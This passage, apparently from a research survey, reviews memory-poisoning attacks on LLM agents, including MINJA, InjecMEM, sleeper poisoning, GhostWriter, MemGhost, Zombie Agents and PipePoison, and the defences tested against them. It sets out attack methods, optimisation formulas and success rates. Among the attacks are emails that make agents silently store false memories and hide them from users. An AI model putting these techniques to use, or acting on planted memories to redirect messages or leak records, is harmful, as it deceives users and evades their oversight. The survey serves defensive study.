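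Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, re-tested the attack on a health-record agent whose memory already held correct answers about the victim. They used one pair of patients, one test question about the length of an intensive care stay, and 50 differently worded indication prompts. Each attack used two messages, and the agent retrieved the three closest records. In the harder condition, the memory started with six genuine records, two of them about the victim. The researchers also tried four attack messages, which made no significant difference, and then raised the number of retrieved records.

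| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six genuine records | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six genuine records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six genuine records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The rise in the last two rows is partly due to the small size of the store. With six genuine records and four attack messages, it held about ten records, so retrieving ten returned nearly everything. GPT-4o-mini still gave the wrong patient's data only 38% of the time, which suggests that correct examples also make the model less likely to follow poisoned ones in its context.

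Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very difficult in a real hospital system, which might hold millions of records. But their version of the attack was weaker than the original. It used two or four messages, while Dong and colleagues used dozens. Progressive shortening stops before the note is gone in the example Sunil and colleagues give, so the poisoned questions remained long. Their agent also ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. A 100-character note adds about 100 edits, even if the rest of the question matches the victim's exactly, while a genuine question on a different matter about the same patient might be only 30 edits away.

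In August 2026, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind AgentPoison, ran a larger test in *MAFIA*, using MINJA as the baseline for their own attack. Their agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini with thousands of genuine records in memory. They added an auditor, a language model that screens each new record for signs of an attack before the agent stores it. The last row covers a software-engineering agent, which the attack steered towards a different AI model from the one requested.

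| Agent and dataset | Genuine records | MINJA injection | MINJA attack success | Attack success with auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | about 5,800 | 84.6% | 60.1% | 8.4% |
| EHRAgent, eICU | about 5,800 | 83.0% | 66.3% | 0% |
| RAP, Webshop | 2,000 | 32.2% | 8.9% | 0% |
| Data Interpreter, Hugging Face Hub | 2,000 | 98.2% | 29.6% | 14.8% |

Surprisingly, MINJA did better on MIMIC-III against 5,800 genuine records than it had against 100. The choice of embedder probably explains part of this. On one patient pair, the four retrieved records included at least one poisoned record for 75.7% of questions with the embedder in the table, but for only 30.1% with MiniLM, which Dong and colleagues had used for EHRAgent. They found little difference between embedders, but their memory stores were much smaller.

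Chen, Gao and colleagues also removed all genuine records about the patients under attack from the MIMIC-III store. The 60.1% result therefore shows that MINJA can work despite thousands of records about other people. The re-test by Sunil and colleagues suggests that a few correct records about the victim can stop a weak version of the attack. Neither experiment tested the full attack against a large store that includes the victim's own history, as a hospital's would.

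Crowding only partly explains the low success rate on the shopping agent. The newer model also often failed to produce the attacker's reasoning, even when the attacker prompted it directly. Its injection rate was 32.2%, compared with 99.3% for GPT-4o in the original experiment.

### Can a filter catch the queries?

The attacker has to send the note at least once, so a filter could scan queries for it. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag suspicious queries, first with a prompt written to catch claims that one patient's or drug's data is stored under another's, and then with a general prompt about potential risk.

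| Agent and dataset | Caught by tailored prompt | Caught by general prompt | Genuine queries flagged by general prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | 131 of 135 | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
| EHRAgent, eICU | 130 of 135 | 121 of 135 | 3 of 50 |
| RAP | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| Question answering | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 | 2 of 50 |

Dong and colleagues take this as evidence of a basic limit, because a precise prompt does not carry over to other agents and a general one raises false alarms. The limit may be less strict in practice, since a hospital knows what its own agent does and can write a prompt for it, although an attacker could then reword the note. The false alarms were also concentrated in MIMIC-III. In the 2026 test by Chen, Gao and colleagues, a general auditing prompt flagged 68.9% of MINJA's records on one MIMIC-III pair and none of 60 genuine ones.

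MINJA's notes are easy to spot because they openly tell the agent what to do. According to *MemIncept*, a later query-only attack, earlier injections that change the agent's behaviour tend to look malicious, while those that look harmless tend to have less effect. *MemIncept* tries to avoid this trade-off by using a set of harmless-looking queries that work together.

### Who approves a record?

In the general setting that Dong and colleagues describe, the agent uses the user's feedback on each answer to decide whether to store the record. Because the user who asks the question also gives the feedback, an attacker can approve the wrong answer they wanted. The shopping agent stores only the runs that its user judged correct. EHRAgent and the question-answering agent store everything, because their users often can't tell whether an answer is right. With such an agent, a doctor who unknowingly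 receives B's data would also leave another poisoned record about A.

The approval could come from a separate check. Sunil and colleagues built one that gives each candidate record a trust score between 0 and 1, based on signs of unsafe code, the code's relevance to the question, known attack phrases and agreement with the correct answer. A benchmark includes the correct answer, but a hospital would rarely have it.

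With GPT-4o-mini, the check rejected all 23 records it assessed, so the agent's memory gained no records. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, including 54 poisoned ones. Every accepted record had a score of 1.0, so a later filter on the same scores could not have separated the poisoned records from the genuine ones.

### InjecMEM's single message

MINJA needs dozens of messages per victim term. A limit on each user's queries might stop it, although Dong and colleagues point out that several attackers could share the work. InjecMEM, by Tian and colleagues, needs a single interaction. The attacker's message contains keywords and typical questions that tie it to a topic, along with a short string that makes the model give a fixed reply.

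The string has to work wherever the record ends up in the model's context, because the attacker doesn't know what else the agent will retrieve. Tian and colleagues therefore optimise it over 13 simulated prompts and several positions in each, using the model's gradients to choose replacement tokens. In their tests, older methods that assume a fixed prompt never produced the target reply.

The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a memory system called MemoryOS. After the attack, the agent retrieved the planted record for 61.4% of first questions on the topic, 42.6% of the first ten and 35.4% of the first fifty. These rates average 46.5%. The attack succeeded in 76.6% of cases where the record was retrieved, which gives an end-to-end success rate of 35.6%. The paper's introduction gives 35.4% as the maximum retrieval rate, which implies an end-to-end rate of 27%. On MemGPT,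 another memory system, the end-to-end rate was 18.1%. After the attack, the researchers added only conversations on other topics, so the planted record did not compete with new genuine records on the target topic.

| | MINJA | InjecMEM |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 60 to 90 per victim term | 1 |
| Access to the store | None | None |
| Knowledge of the model | None | Its weights, or those of a close relative |
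| What the store ends up with | Worked examples that the agent wrote | The attacker's own text with the agent's reply |
| What activates it | A particular name or term | A question on a broad topic |
| Tested outcome | A plausible answer about the wrong thing | A fixed, insulting refusal |

InjecMEM needs less contact with the agent than MINJA but more knowledge of it. A string optimised on the 7B version of Qwen2.5 had no effect on the 3B and 14B versions. Optimising on the 1.5B and 7B versions together raised the success rate after retrieval to 64.2% on the 14B version. A string that Tian and colleagues optimised on Qwen and Mistral models did not work on Llama, but joining three strings, one for each family, worked on all three. These results matter for agents built on open models but are not evidence that the attack works on closed ones.

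The planted text is also more unusual than a MINJA record. A perplexity filter strict enough to block it completely also rejected 71.8% of genuine records. Three other detectors reduced the end-to-end rate only to between 26.7% and 29.8%.

### What separating users' memories prevents

Both attacks are much harder if each user has a separate memory, because the attacker's messages then only affect the attacker's own sessions. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mem0 all tie each user's memory to an identifier that other users cannot reach. MINJA as published would fail against a consumer assistant of this kind. Dong and colleagues argue that shared memory is common and cite a ChatGPT setting that they describe as letting users share saved memories, but that setting concerns the use of people's data to improve OpenAI's models, not the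 retrieval of one user's records for another.

Shared memory is more plausible inside an organisation. Sunil and colleagues argue that hospital staff benefit from each other's past queries, and researchers are still building systems on this idea. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) describes a memory that shares reusable experiences between users but keeps personal preferences apart. This protects privacy but would not necessarily stop MINJA, whose records look like reusable experiences. An organisation that separates its memory from everyone else's can still be exposed to its own staff, or to anyone who gains access to a staff account.

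Shared memory also causes errors when nobody is attacking. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave EHRAgent harmless requests containing local conventions, such as one user's instruction to read "last year" as the past 12 months. They then had other users ask related questions that the agent would otherwise have answered correctly. The earlier request changed the outcome in 59.6% of cases on MIMIC-III and 70.7% on eICU. Yang and colleagues chose the related questions deliberately, so these rates don't show how often this would happen in daily use. Having a model remove such conventions from each record before storage reduced the eICU rate to about 33%, and reduced the rate from 57% to 6% for a Slack assistant whose shared memory held only conversation. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the code in EHRAgent's records, which can preserve a convention after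 it has been removed from the text.

Separate memories would prevent these mix-ups and block MINJA's direct route, but they wouldn't stop an attacker from acting as the victim. Dong and colleagues consider account hijacking easier than getting privileged access to the memory store. Someone who has taken over an account can often do harm immediately, so the main advantage of also poisoning the memory is that the records remain after the owner recovers the account.

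Separating users' memories also doesn't block content that arrives through the victim's own tools. Tian and colleagues describe a compromised tool that returns an email containing the planted text. The victim's agent saves it, and the record stays after someone repairs the tool. Gao and colleagues tested a related attack, in which a malicious tool plants lasting instructions in an agent's memory that make it send the user's private records to the attacker. Even with the user's memory fully separated from everyone else's, the attack extracted 47.0% of the records after the user had triggered the tool 20 times.

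## How can a web page, document or email plant a false memory?

An attacker with no account on the victim's agent can still get a record into its memory by controlling something the agent reads. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a shared document, and text in the document leads the assistant to note that this user wants all exported files uploaded to a server the attacker controls. The assistant saves this note itself, during the user's own session. Weeks later the user asks for an export, and the assistant uploads the files to that server.

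The planted record is usually a sentence or two stating a false preference, fact or rule. The attacker needs very little access, but they can't see whether the write worked, don't know which model will read the text, and can't control what the user asks later.

### One passage for many documents

Pulipaka and colleagues call this attack sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker chooses a target memory, puts it into a reusable passage, and adds the passage to an otherwise genuine document. The passage has to get the model to save that memory whatever the document is about.

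To find such a passage, they had one language model write candidates and a second review the failures and suggest changes. They used a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as the practice target. They ranked the resulting 30 candidates on Claude Haiku 4.5, ranked the best ten again on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and kept one. The search did not use any of the six models in the main test, so the results measure how well the passage transfers to new models.

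A separate step makes the record easier to retrieve. The attacker writes a set Q of questions that the user might plausibly ask, and a language model proposes rewordings m of the target memory. Each rewording gets its average similarity to those questions, where E is an embedder:

score(m) = (1 / |Q|) · Σ cos(E(m), E(q))

Another model filters out rewordings that change the meaning, and the best remaining one becomes the target memory. The selected rewordings tend to be longer and closer to how a user would phrase a request. In one case, a preference for offer letters without a certain liability clause became a request for a finished hiring packet that omitted the clause from the letter, the agreement and the supporting paperwork.

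### Which models store the false memory?

The main test had 700 pairs of a document and a target memory. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court cases, code and patents. In 500 pairs, the target concerned behaviour, such as a favourite brand, a political belief or an invented debt. The other 200 concerned actions an agent would take with its tools, such as sending data somewhere. In half of the cases, the store already held genuine memories. A write counted only if a judging model found that the stored text kept the attacker's meaning.

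Pulipaka and colleagues tested two setups, one in which the assistant's own model decided what to save and another in which a separate memory manager decided after reading the finished conversation. The table gives the write rates.

| Model | Behaviour, assistant writes | Behaviour, manager writes | Action, assistant writes | Action, manager writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
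| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

The highest rate in the table, 99.8% for GPT-5.5, applies only to behaviour goals when the assistant writes to memory. For action goals with a manager, the same model's rate is less than half that. The manager had a lower write rate than the assistant in every comparison, although Pulipaka and colleagues regard managers as a security weakness.

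Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant model, mostly because it refused openly. Other models that failed to store the memory tended to ignore it silently. Sonnet 4.6 still stored nearly two thirds of the behaviour goals, so its resistance depends heavily on the attacker's goal. Across the models, product promotion and sabotage of routine work were among the easiest goals to plant, while data theft and invented personal details were among the harder ones.

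The software around the model also affects the write rate. GPT-5.5's dropped when Pulipaka and colleagues ran it with prompts and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini. Claude stayed fairly resistant to action goals even in more permissive set-ups, which they interpret as an effect of safety training. Some set-ups used leaked or reconstructed system prompts, so they only approximate the commercial products.

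A simpler attack hides the target memory in a fake user review. For behaviour goals, when the assistant wrote the memory, this attack succeeded 79.0% of the time on DeepSeek, 3.0% on GPT-5.4 and 0% on Claude. The elaborate search was therefore hardly necessary for the weaker models.

### What happens in later sessions

To measure retrieval and use, Pulipaka and colleagues placed 400 of the targets in a store with genuine memories, whether or not a given model would have written them. Otherwise there would have been too few successful writes on Claude to study. They then tested behaviour goals in a new conversation of three to six turns, and action goals in a task in a simulated OpenClaw environment. Half the later queries were on the same topic as the planted record. A separate model chose which records to retrieve.

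| Goal | Later query | Retrieval rate | Use rate once retrieved | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Related | 90–95% | 42–85% | 41.0–73.9% |
| Behaviour | Unrelated | 3–8% | 0–6% | 0–1.0% |
| Action | Related | 94–98% | 60–89% | 3.0–66.0% |
| Action | Unrelated | 13–18% | 6–17% | 0–5.0% |

Each range runs from the lowest to the highest result among the six models. The end-to-end figures come from separate runs that joined all three stages. A planted record almost never has an effect when the user asks about something else, which helps the attack stay hidden but forces the attacker to guess the topic. Pulipaka and colleagues found that the records worked best when they looked like useful context for the task, because the model could follow them and still seem to do what the user wanted.

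Storing a false memory more often does not always make an attack more successful overall. For behaviour goals and related queries, multiplying the three stage rates gives about 39% for GPT-5.4 and 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude stored the false memory far less often (64.2% against 99.4%) but used it more often once retrieved (69% against 42%). These estimates are rough. The same calculation gives 79% for GPT-5.4 on action goals, whereas no model exceeded 66.0% when the stages ran together.

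Pulipaka and colleagues also tried attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory on live websites. These planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4 with extended thinking, in 24 of 25 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 22 of 25 on Kimi K2.6. Because only successful attacks were retested, 96% is not Claude's overall write rate. The result shows that laboratory successes carry over to the real products, even though the laboratory tests used reconstructed prompts.

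### Can a better system prompt stop the write?

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to form memories from outside content. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a plain instruction to do this and a version refined by GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to its failures. They also tested marking, which wraps outside content in tags that label it as untrusted and adds a strict reminder, and marking combined with the plain instruction.

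They then reran the attack search with the defence switched on to produce an adapted passage. Each cell below gives the write rate for the original passage, then for the adapted one. All figures are percentages for behaviour goals with the assistant writing.

| Model | No defence | Plain instruction | GEPA instruction | Marking | Marking and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 / 93.2 | 0 / 2.6 | 69.6 / 84.0 | 16.0 / 26.4 |
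| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 / 90.4 | 1.2 / 15.2 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 1.8 / 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 / 6.6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 / 98.8 | 6.2 / 64.6 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 / 96.6 | 0.4 / 25.2 | 78.8 / 67.4 | 68.2 / 56.4 |

One added instruction cut the attack's success rate on Gemini from 88.6% to zero but barely changed it on GPT-5.4. When the attack was adapted to the GEPA instruction, its success rate on Kimi rose from 6.2% to 64.6%. Marking held up well on Kimi but poorly on DeepSeek. Operators could probably pick a prompt that works for their model, but none of these prompts works for all six models. With the plain and GEPA instructions, the models still saved memories when a user asked directly.

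The adapted passage was sometimes less effective than the original, for example on Claude with the plain instruction. The search uses a small stand-in model, so a determined attacker could get stronger results.

Detection may be more promising. In the best case, a language model that scans each document before the assistant reads it, and tries to cut out the planted passage, scored above 0.96 at locating it. Simple classifiers that use the model's internal activations could also tell poisoned documents from clean ones. After training on only 125 documents, their AUROC, the chance of ranking a random poisoned document above a random clean one, was above 0.95. The poisoned documents in these tests shared one style of passage, which is easier to detect than a false statement in ordinary prose.

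### Commands, repetition and plain facts

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, around that difference. Its 3,240 attack cases target the four routes into memory (a direct instruction, a standing policy, compaction and the creation of skills). Each case gives the agent an ordinary task, such as reading an email or running a script, with poisoned content in the material. After the session, a judging model checks the memory store for the attacker's message. The agent is then asked a related question in a new session to test whether the message affects its answer.

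Four of the six classes of attack can plant a false memory through a web page, document or email. MPBench calls the first two explicit command insertion, which openly orders the agent to save something, and conditional command insertion, which orders it to do so if a condition is met. Compaction poisoning repeats a claim in varied wording so that the summarising model treats it as important. The attacker can also lengthen the text so that compaction happens while the claim is still in the context window. Policy-conformant fact injection contains no order. For example, a network guide states that staff normally re-enter their passwords at a certain address, and the agent saves this as useful knowledge. The other two classes fabricate past successes and skills.

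The table gives the write rate, the share of written records that influenced the later session, and the product of the two. Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

| Attack | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% × 44.23% = 8% | 42.67% × 86.33% = 37% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% × 13.79% = 9% | 76.00% × 92.76% = 70% |
| Compaction poisoning | 45.10% × 11.31% = 5% | 85.17% × 69.86% = 59% |
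| Plain fact | 8.33% × 5.93% = 0.5% | 64.50% × 42.12% = 27% |

Planting a plain fact almost never worked on OpenClaw. It worked about a quarter of the time on Hermes, which saves memories more freely and loads them automatically. Both rates may be higher in real deployments, because in domains such as email and web browsing the benchmark labelled the poisoned content as untrusted and told the agent to treat it that way.

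Attacks that state a plain fact are also the hardest to filter. Dash and colleagues call an attack strong-signal if its text contains a recognisable pattern, such as a command or heavy repetition, and weak-signal if it reads like legitimate content. Weak-signal attacks include plain facts and the two fabricated-success classes. They tested four prompt-injection defences on these cases and on 2,997 harmless ones, then retrained or adapted three of the defences for memory poisoning.

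| Detector | Strong-signal caught | Weak-signal caught | Harmless content flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| CommandSans | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| PromptArmor | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48.33% | 46.66% | 5.33% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 72.78% | 43.33% | 8.67% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 74.45% | 42.34% | 2.67% |

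PromptArmor, which uses a large language model to look for injected instructions, was the best of the original four, yet it missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks. Retraining PIGuard closed the gap between the two kinds of attack, but it still caught fewer than half of either. No version caught more than 47% of weak-signal attacks. Dash and colleagues conclude that the check belongs where the agent writes to memory, because a system can check there whether the source has any authority over the subject. A sentence about company passwords may be normal in itself, but it should raise suspicion when it comes from a stranger's document.

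### GhostWriter and a check on each record

An email can plant a false memory simply by stating a false fact. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes an attack called GhostWriter, in which an email claims, for example, that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address to memory, and when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, it sends the message to the attacker.

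Torres and colleagues wrote 16 scenarios delivered by email or calendar invitation and ran each five times. They tested five published memory systems, each with four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash). Every agent had first processed a simulated working week of messages and meetings. The planted content entered memory in about 98% of attempts, because most of these systems store whatever arrives. The agents acted on it in about 60% of cases. Agents using ExpeL acted on it least often, in 28% to 63% of cases depending on the model. ExpeL stores past action plans as examples, which gives a planted statement less authority.

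Each attack also came in two tones, one that gives orders and one that states facts or makes polite requests. PromptArmor, running on GPT-5.4-mini, flagged 85% of the attacks that gave orders and 6% of the others. DataFilter flagged no attacks in either tone. PromptArmor's 79-point gap is wider than the one in MPBench, although 16 scenarios are a small sample.

Their defence, AM-Sentry, has a language model judge each record before it enters the store. The simplest setting asks only whether the record would be useful. The middle setting scores its origin o, trustworthiness r, type t and utility u, each from 0 to 1, and computes

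usefulness = 0.6u + 0.4r

vulnerability = t · (1 − o)

The record enters memory if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. Its type and origin determine its vulnerability. The suggested type scores are 1.0 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.5 for a preference, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a fact. The origin scores are 0.8 for an internal sender, 0.5 for a client, 0.2 for an untrusted sender and 0 for an unknown one.

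| Type of record | Internal sender | Client | Untrusted sender | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Workflow | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Preference | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Contact details | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Fact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only three of the twenty combinations reach 0.6. A false email address counts as contact details, so it passes this test whoever sent it. If the judge considers the address essential, it also passes the usefulness test, even with zero trust. This is probably one reason the middle setting still let through at least 70% of the polite attacks on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini.

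The strictest setting uses a seven-point checklist. It rejects a record outright if the judge thinks it could cause harm, for example by redirecting messages, and a second judge looks for signs that an injection manipulated the first. This reduced the write rate to 15% on average for GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek and Gemini, but the rate was 77% for Llama, a much smaller model. Torres and colleagues then added a screen that judges records again at retrieval, and overall attack success fell below 12% on the first three models and to 20% on Llama.

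Performance fell only slightly on their own test of recall and tool use. For the A-Mem memory system, the similarity between the agent's answers and the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on most models. The test covers one simulated week, they chose the weights in the formulas by intuition, and no attacker tried to evade the checklist. The results from Pulipaka and colleagues on adapted passages suggest that the lack of such an attacker matters.

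### One email that the agent doesn't mention

Many assistants announce what they save, so a user might notice a strange new memory and delete it. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an attack as successful only if the agent stores the false memory, gives no sign of it in its reply, and acts on it in a later session. The attacker sends a single email and receives no feedback.

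The WhisperBench benchmark uses a real mail server. The agent reads an inbox that contains one malicious email among ordinary ones. It does so either when the user asks (foreground) or on a schedule while the user is away (background). Background agents notify the user only if something meets a set condition, so silence is normal.

The attack, MemGhost, is a language model trained to write such emails. During training, each email goes to a local imitation of a personal agent, and the reward is

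reward = write score × (stealth score + λ)

The write score is zero if the agent stores nothing in memory, and it falls to a fifth if the agent stores the record in notes it must search for rather than in a file that loads every session. Because of the small constant λ, an email still gets some reward when the agent stores the memory but mentions it, so the model that writes the emails can learn to cause the write first and hide it later. After training, this model produces an email for a new target memory in one pass.

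The table shows end-to-end success on 56 test cases that were not in the training set. GPT-5.4 ran on OpenClaw, and Sonnet 4.6 ran on Anthropic's Claude Code software kit.

| Model | Background | Foreground |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75.0% | 42.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 21.4% |

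Simple hand-written injections never succeeded on GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. MiniMax's foreground rate was low because the model tends to include its reasoning in its visible replies, which exposes the attack. Zhang and colleagues point out that better-disciplined models, which work without commentary and report briefly, make the attack harder to notice.

The filter on the test cases raises these numbers. Zhang and colleagues wrote 200 candidate cases, placed each false memory directly into OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and kept the 108 that changed its behaviour. The 87.5% therefore applies to false memories that this agent and model were known to act on, and an attacker with an arbitrary goal should expect a lower rate. The benchmark is better evidence of how well attacks write and conceal false memories than of how often agents act on them.

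MemGhost also got its content into Sonnet 4.6's memory in 73.2% of background cases, whereas Pulipaka and colleagues had reached 6.5% on action goals and 64.2% on behaviour goals. The experiments used different agent software, targets and attacks, so we can't tell from them which difference matters. MemGhost writes a new email for each target, while Pulipaka and colleagues reuse one passage. Still, Claude's low figure in the earlier test evidently isn't a fixed property of the model.

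Existing defences helped unevenly. DataSentinel, which inspects incoming text, missed 91.59% of the emails. AgentDoG, which reviews the agent's whole record of actions, missed 93.46% on OpenClaw but only 40.38% on the Claude Code kit. The most effective measure was to end the user's request by asking the agent what it had checked and what actions it had taken. This cut the attack's end-to-end success rate from 75.0% to 1.8% (one case in 56) on OpenClaw, and from 48.2% to 23.2% on Sonnet 4.6.

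However, OpenClaw still stored the false memory in 67.9% of those cases, and the attack failed because the reply revealed it. The user would have to read the reply, recognise the problem and delete the record. Nobody asks such a question during a background run.

### A record that renews itself

A planted record can also disappear, because some agents keep only the most recent text, up to a fixed length, and new text pushes out the old. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) designed a web page that tells the agent to revisit it before every action. Each visit puts the instructions back into recent history, so newer text never pushes them out. In their tests the instructions were still present after more than 20 rounds, when ordinary injections had vanished. This attack depends on the attacker's page staying online, unlike a planted fact that is already in the memory store.

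For agents that search a larger store, the attackers surround copies of the malicious instruction with sentences on many common subjects, so that at least one copy is similar to almost any query. The agent then retrieves the instruction even during unrelated tasks, whereas the false memories planted by Pulipaka and colleagues nearly always stayed dormant during such tasks.

The attack had that reach because the agent saw the poisoned content so many times. In the retrieval test, the agent met it in 300 rounds before the measurement began, and its database of 3,000 entries ended up with about 240 poisoned copies. When the agent retrieved 50 records, about 23 were malicious. Torres and colleagues object that a memory system with simple duplicate removal would not keep hundreds of copies of the same text. The attack paper's case studies, on a medical assistant and a shopping agent, describe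 a single exposure, but they are illustrations without success rates.

Success also depended on how the agent stored its experience. The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent kept its history word for word, about 12% when it wrote reflections instead, and between 3% and 15% when it distilled the experience into refined notes. Yang and colleagues argue that these last two forms of storage are still no real defence, because one stored rule that runs an attacker's command can be serious. That is a fair point about severity, but most of the persistence they measured occurred in systems that store text unchanged. The experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash.

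### Optimising all three stages together

These attacks were tested on different agents, with different goals and measures, so their success rates can't be ranked. In September 2026, Zang and colleagues ran several of them in the same set-up, along with their own attack, PipePoison. They used 300 tasks, three agent frameworks and four memory systems, with GPT-5.4 as the default model. Each memory store held 1,000 genuine records, including the correct answers to the test questions, and the poisoned text was one of three items returned by a tool.

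| Attack | Write rate | Retrieval rate | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zombie Agents | 23.1% | 61.4% | 18.7% |
| GhostWriter | 41.8% | 75.8% | 32.0% |
| Sleeper memory poisoning | 40.6% | 80.5% | 35.7% |
| MINJA, adapted to outside content | 58.3% | 87.6% | 48.2% |
| MemMorph | 63.0% | 85.8% | 54.3% |
| PipePoison | 76.1% | 94.2% | 73.4% |

MemMorph is another attack through outside content. The retrieval column counts any record derived from the poisoned text, even one that has lost the false claim, so the rates in the columns can't be multiplied together. GhostWriter's write rate is less than half of what Torres and colleagues reported, and sleeper poisoning's rate is far below the 99.4% reported for it on GPT-5.4. Zang and colleagues had an interest in beating these attacks and had to adapt them, which may have lowered the rates. But a crowded store that already contains the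 truth is also harder to poison, and more realistic, than the targets in most of the original tests.

PipePoison starts from the observation that rewording a text for one stage can spoil it for another. It runs each draft through a local copy of the whole process and scores writing (w), retrieval (r) and use (u) between 0 and 1. It then computes a loss for each stage:

writing loss = 1 − w

retrieval loss = w · (1 − r)

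use loss = w · r · (1 − u)

The method next improves the stage with the largest loss. With w = 0.3, r = 1 and u = 0.2, the losses are 0.7, 0 and 0.24, so it works on writing first even though use has the lowest score. Improving use would achieve little while the false claim rarely reaches the memory store. The method keeps separate guidance for each stage and changes only the guidance for the stage it is fixing, which limits the damage to the others.

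The attack succeeded in 43% of cases in the main test set-up when the attacker's only feedback was the final outcome. Scoring the stages independently raised this to 52%, and linking them as above raised it to 73%. PipePoison succeeded in 58% to 74% of cases against combinations of software and models that the attacker had not practised on. Practising longer, under a stricter stopping rule, raised success to 91% on the set-up used for practice but lowered it to between 46% and 58% elsewhere.

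Zang and colleagues then tested eight defences, one at a time, against the same attack. Without a defence, the attack's success rate was 67% to 73% across four set-ups. A filter for improbable text made little difference, and a GPT-5.4 detector built to spot memory manipulation cut the rate to 51% to 57%. Labelling records that came from tools as untrusted, a basic form of provenance, cut it to 51% to 56%. The strongest defence was conflict resolution, in which the memory system compares inconsistent records and consolidates them, and it cut the rate to 41% to 48%. It probably benefited from the correct answers already in the store, whereas a false claim about something the user has never mentioned would not conflict with any record.

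The attacker in these tests did not know about the defences, so the remaining success rates could rise if an attacker adapted to them. The rates could also differ on newer models. The tests used GPT-5.4 by default, which is older than the GPT-5.5 that Pulipaka and colleagues tested in May. The results from Pulipaka and colleagues show how much the effect of the same text can vary between models.

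## Why does an agent copy a success that never happened?

If an agent learns from its past tasks, an attacker can plant a record of a task that never took place. The record contains a request, an approach and a successful outcome, and the approach includes an unsafe step, such as skipping a check or fetching settings from the attacker's server. When a similar task comes up, the agent retrieves the record and repeats the step. The attack needs no trigger phrase, because the ordinary wording of the task is enough to retrieve the record.

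### Agents follow their own records, right or wrong

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the more a new task resembles the task in a retrieved record, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. They call this experience following, and they measured its effects with no attacker present. Three agents, running mostly on GPT-4o-mini, each did a long series of tasks under four policies for adding records to memory. The figures are the percentages of tasks done correctly.

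| What the agent adds to memory | Health records | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Every finished task | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Tasks that a language model approves | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Tasks with a correct result | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

The first two agents did clearly worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. A wrong record led to a wrong answer, which went into memory and misled the agent again. The last policy did best, but it relied on the benchmark's correct answers, which an agent in real use doesn't have.

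The outcome recorded in memory matters as well as the approach. In *The Envelope Layer*, Han (2026) ran a small test of one model. The model failed to refuse a harmful request in 40% of runs when it had no memory of the request, in 81.2% when its memory recorded an earlier success, and in 6.2% when its memory recorded a failure.

### How MemoryGraft plants a history

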